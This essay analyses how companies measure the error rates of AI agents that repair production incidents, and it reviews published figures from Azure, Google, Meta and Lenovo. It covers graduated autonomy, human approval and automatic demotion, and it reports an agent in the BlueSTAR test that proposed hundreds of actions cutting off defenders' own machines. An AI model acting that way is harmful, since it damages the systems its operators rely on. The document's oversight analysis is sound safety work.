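The number of cases a class needs depends on how much harm a wrong repair can do. The table uses the earlier rule for when to act and a gain of $5,000 for each correct repair.

| Average harm of a wrong repair | Highest acceptable share of wrong repairs | Clean cases needed | Time at ten a month |
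|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 71% | 3 | Under a month |
| $50,000 | 9.1% | 32 | About 3 months |
| $500,000 | 0.99% | About 300 | 2.5 years |
| $2 million | 0.25% | About 1,200 | 10 years |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, because 3/*n* is inaccurate for a few cases.)

Few companies will wait ten years. Adding a precondition is usually a faster way to move a class of repairs up the table. The check is an ordinary program, so a company can test it thousands of times in a day without a real incident. If no check can prevent the damage, a person should keep approving the repair.

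If an agent makes one error in *n* cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/*n*. One error in 300 cases therefore raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Getting it back below 1% takes about 175 more cases without an error, or almost a year and a half.

### When old cases stop counting

The calculation assumes that the next incident resembles the previous ones and that the same agent handles it. A new model version breaks the second assumption. *AURA* (2026), which describes an agent that diagnoses recommender systems, reports re-testing prompts against historical results before each model upgrade, because a new model can change how the agent behaves. If the shop's vendor replaces the model every three months, each version handles only 30 cases in the class, which can show at best that the error rate is below 10%. The shop can ask the vendor to keep an old version available,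 but it can't postpone the change forever.

Infrastructure changes have the same effect. Suppose the shop splits checkout into two services that must run matching versions. A connection leak still has the same signature, but rolling back only one service now breaks the other. Two hundred successful rollbacks from before the split give no evidence about that risk.

A large set of cases may also contain only a few independent ones. If a fault in one region sets off ten alarms and the agent handles all ten correctly, that may count as only one success. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. If 300 cases come from 30 outages with ten alarms each, and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 55 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. The GuardedAct experiment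 has a similar limit, since its 500 trials repeat five scenarios 100 times each.

An agent can create the correlation itself. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a Microsoft Azure system that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to find the device behind a network incident. Early versions took in health summaries from neighbouring services, and some of those summaries were based on CoreSec's own past diagnoses. Once CoreSec had identified a switch as the cause of one incident, the summary counted as new evidence against that switch in the next, which sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours. The engineers removed those inputs. A language-model agent that searches old incident reports runs the same risk if it wrote some of the diagnoses in them.

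### Google's labels and nightly tests

Google tests its agents on past incidents for which it knows what the engineers did. A program called IRM-Analyzer reads chat messages, incident notes and typed commands and puts the engineers' actions in order. From such records Google produces labels, the answers that count as right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish three grades:

- **Bronze:** a program assigns the label by rules of thumb.
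- **Silver:** a program assigns the label, and Google calibrates its confidence against gold labels and requires a minimum quality.
- **Gold:** a human expert has verified the label.

Wrong labels can make the measured error rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent is right in 95% of cases and the bronze labels in 90%. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree in 85.5% of cases, and the agent looks worse than it is. But if the agent and the labelling program both blame the latest release without evidence and are wrong, a wrong repair counts as correct. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents and uses their answers to estimate the agent's true precision, the share of its proposed repairs that are right.

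Experts' time is scarce, so Google collects gold labels during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which repairs ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little of the engineer's time, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, which then becomes a gold label. To measure how often that happens, a second engineer could label a sample of the incidents without seeing the suggestions.

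Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents, and the results help decide whether a new version may be released. A language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and the choice of tools. A fixed program grades the proposed repair, using the exact matching described earlier.

Exact matching gives the same result every time, and a persuasive explanation can't influence it. But it measures agreement with the engineer, not whether the repair worked. An agent fails if it proposes a rollback when the engineer switched off a feature flag, even if the rollback was an equally good fix. It passes if it proposes restarting the shop's leaking checkout service and the engineer did only that, even though the leak remains. Each label should also record whether the fault came back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the agents' precision or the number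 of gold labels.

### When a language model grades the agent

A language model can grade thousands of investigations overnight, but its own errors limit how accurately it can measure an agent's error rate. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software security, cites a test in which a model judging security patches agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. If a grader of operations agents were equally accurate, and misjudged 15% of good repairs and 15% of bad ones, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would appear to fail in 15.7% of cases. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would appear to fail in 18.5%, only slightly more often, although it actually fails five times as often.

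Real graders may be more accurate on incidents than on patches, and their errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Those errors could be harder to detect, though, if the grader uses the same model as the agent and accepts the agent's wrong explanation.

The only way to check a grader is to compare its scores with people's. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for an agent that investigates incidents but makes no repairs. Two experts scored a sample of investigations without seeing the grader's scores, and settled their disagreements before comparing their scores with the grader's. The grader gives separate scores for whether the agent found the exact cause, how useful its direction was and how well each claim was supported, so a lucky guess doesn't hide a bad investigation. The paper's description of the comparison doesn't include how often the grader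 agreed with the experts.

A grader is most useful for deciding which cases people should read. The shop's engineers could read every case the grader marks as doubtful, plus a random sample of the ones it passes to find errors it missed.

### From replay to acting alone

An agent can earn the right to act alone in stages, each of which exposes errors that the previous one can't.

In a **replay of past incidents**, the agent investigates each incident from saved data. Ghosh and colleagues give it the original alarm and the stored responses of its tools, and withhold everything that engineers wrote later, because later reports contain the answer. Replay can't reproduce live permissions, rate limits or timing. Meta leaves out incidents without a reliable answer, and these may be the hardest. If the agent chooses the right repair for all 40 of the shop's past incidents in a class, its error rate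 in choosing repairs for that class is probably below about 7%. The set should include false alarms and incidents that needed a person, or replay won't measure how often the agent acts needlessly or fails to escalate.

When an agent **runs silently beside engineers**, it receives live alarms and records what it would do, but changes nothing. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on defence against hackers, shows how much trouble this can prevent. In a test network under attack, the agent proposed 469 actions. Only 18 had the right target, and 313 would have cut the defenders' own machine off from the network. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, and it worked from raw event data. A version that received condensed signals proposed only four actions. All four were correct, which is encouraging, but so small a sample is consistent with an error rate as high as 53%.

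Silent running can't show whether a repair would have lasted or done harm, because the agent doesn't carry it out. Engineers also change the system while the agent is still investigating, so the team should judge the agent's first proposal against the state of the system when the agent made it.

**Approval of each action.** The agent's repairs reach production once an engineer approves them, so the shop can measure harm and see which faults come back. Engineers stop some of the worst proposals, so counting only the approved ones would make the agent look safer than it is. Every proposal that an engineer rightly rejects has to count as an error. The shop should also review a sample of approved repairs, since engineers sometimes approve bad ones.

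**Autonomy for one class.** The agent acts alone on one class of problem and needs approval for everything else. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* bases the move to this stage on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, the share of unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollback frequency and how often people override the agent. All five must stay within set limits for a minimum period, but the paper doesn't give the limits or the period.

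The same system removes the agent's authority for a class of repairs if failures in that class exceed a limit. If failures rise across all classes, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Repeated overrides by engineers trigger a review. This is more precise than the emergency stop described earlier, because the agent can still make reliable repairs after losing authority for an unreliable one.

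How quickly an agent loses autonomy over a class of cases should depend on how much damage a wrong repair could do. If it could destroy data, one error is enough. If it would do little damage, the team could demote the agent after three failures in the last 20 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of failing three or more times in 20 cases, while one whose error rate has risen to 30% has a 96% chance. A stricter rule would catch a bad agent sooner but would also demote a good one more often.

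After a demotion, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The engineers find the cause, add the incident to the replay set and start a new count after the fix. They should also check other classes that use the same tool or data. If the agent misread the release record for checkout, it may also be misreading the records for the other 199 services.

The agent can be demoted automatically only for errors that are detected automatically, and some errors set off no alarm. If it adds 20 replicas to a healthy service, for example, customers notice nothing, but the shop pays more. An engineer therefore has to keep reading a random sample of apparently successful cases for as long as the agent acts alone.

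### "No critical incidents" in Azure's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, published in June 2026, describes agents that repair Azure's network without asking a person. It reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types and act needlessly in less than 5% of cases, with "zero critical incidents". It doesn't give the number of incidents, repairs or rollbacks, or the dates of the deployment, and says only that the deployment lasted "multiple months".

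The phrase "zero critical incidents" also needs careful reading. The paper follows it by saying that the safety framework kept potentially harmful actions from reaching production without proper verification, which describes how the checks worked rather than what happened to customers. Elsewhere, the paper does say that no needless repair had an effect visible to customers.

The less-than-5% figure is also ambiguous. If it is a share of all incidents, and one in ten incidents is a false alarm, an agent could act on almost half of the false alarms and still meet it.

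Malik's companion paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), describes a network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human help, and the number of incident types they handled grew from 12 to 47 in six months. They caused no incidents at the two highest severity levels. Earlier, when people still made the decisions, the agents' recommendations were right in 94% of cases.

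Malik doesn't say how many incidents qualified, which makes the safety claim hard to judge. Six months at 3,000 a day is about 540,000 incidents. If a tenth led to an autonomous repair, having no severe incidents in 54,000 repairs supports a rate below one in 18,000, assuming the repairs were independent. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is one in 1,800. Either result would be good. But 35 of the 47 types were new, and the absence of severe incidents overall doesn't show that each new type is safe. The count also excludes less severe incidents.

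The reported speed has a similar weakness. The time to resolution fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes, but the first figure covers common types of incident, and the second covers only incidents the agents resolved alone. Some of the difference may come from the agents handling easier incidents.

### Other counts from Microsoft, Meta and Lenovo

Gaikwad and Pandey publish the most complete counts. CoreSec processed 712,345 incidents in three years across more than 60 Azure regions. It now gives no cause in 1.5% of cases and a wrong cause in less than 1%. It has triggered about 700 wrong mitigations, or 0.1% of incidents. The older system, which added weighted scores, identified the wrong device in 18% to 22% of cases. When CoreSec gives no cause, it blocks automatic repairs and lists the missing data so engineers know where to start.

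Even a low error rate produces frequent errors at Azure's size, since 700 wrong mitigations in three years is about one every day and a half. The figures also deserve some caution. The count of 10,685 abstentions is probably an estimate that applies the recent rate to the whole period, because it is exactly 1.5% of all incidents even though CoreSec abstained in 10% of cases at first. The paper also reports that later reviews corrected only about four wrong verdicts a year, perhaps because few incidents get such a review.

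The engineers who wrote the reviews could see CoreSec's verdict, which Gaikwad and Pandey name as their biggest worry. As separate evidence, they report that mistaken mitigations fell by 80%. That is a fivefold drop, compared with a drop of about twentyfold in the share of wrong verdicts. The improvement is probably real, but the engineers' labels may exaggerate it. CoreSec also follows fixed rules, so its record is little help in estimating how often a language model would be wrong.

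Microsoft has published large incident counts for its commercial agent, but they don't show how many faults came back or how many repairs did damage. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents for over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. When Microsoft made the product generally available, it reported more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated". In another post, it described more than 35,000 incidents as "handled autonomously" over nine months, which could include investigations that ended without a repair. If the agent had resolved 750,000 of the 1.5 million incidents and harmed something in one of every thousand it resolved, it would have made 750 harmful repairs.

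Meta and Lenovo report on diagnosis only. Lenovo's agent handled 10,492 incidents in 53 days, and on-call engineers confirmed its diagnosis in 84.09% of them. The other 16% amounts to about 31 wrong or incomplete diagnoses a day, which is tolerable when the agent only advises but would be dangerous if each one led to a repair.

Meta's agent has supported several thousand incidents. It found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta could score and a useful direction in 60%. The rate for exact causes was highest for infrastructure, hardware and network faults, at 55%. It was 30% for memory leaks and exhausted resources, and lowest for experiments on users, at 25%. The shop's connection leak is closest to the memory leaks and exhausted resources, so Meta's 45% average would be a poor guide for it.

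Ghosh and colleagues also report that mitigation took about 52% less time in groups of incidents where teams had written their own instructions for the agent, and 0% to 10% less in groups without such instructions. The comparison is observational, so differences in staffing or in the kinds of incident may explain part of the gap.

*SoK* reports that 0.53% of the fixes OpenAI's Defense Factory made to security flaws in partners' code were rolled back. This rate comes closer to measuring bad changes, but a rollback happens only if someone notices a problem. Unlike a repair at 03:07, a code fix also usually goes through tests before it reaches customers.

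A team could settle the matter with a controlled comparison in production, sending some incidents to an agent that is allowed to act and similar ones to engineers, then counting the recoveries and the damage in each group. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* looked for such evidence in 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only advised people, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within narrow limits, but neither had been tested in this way.
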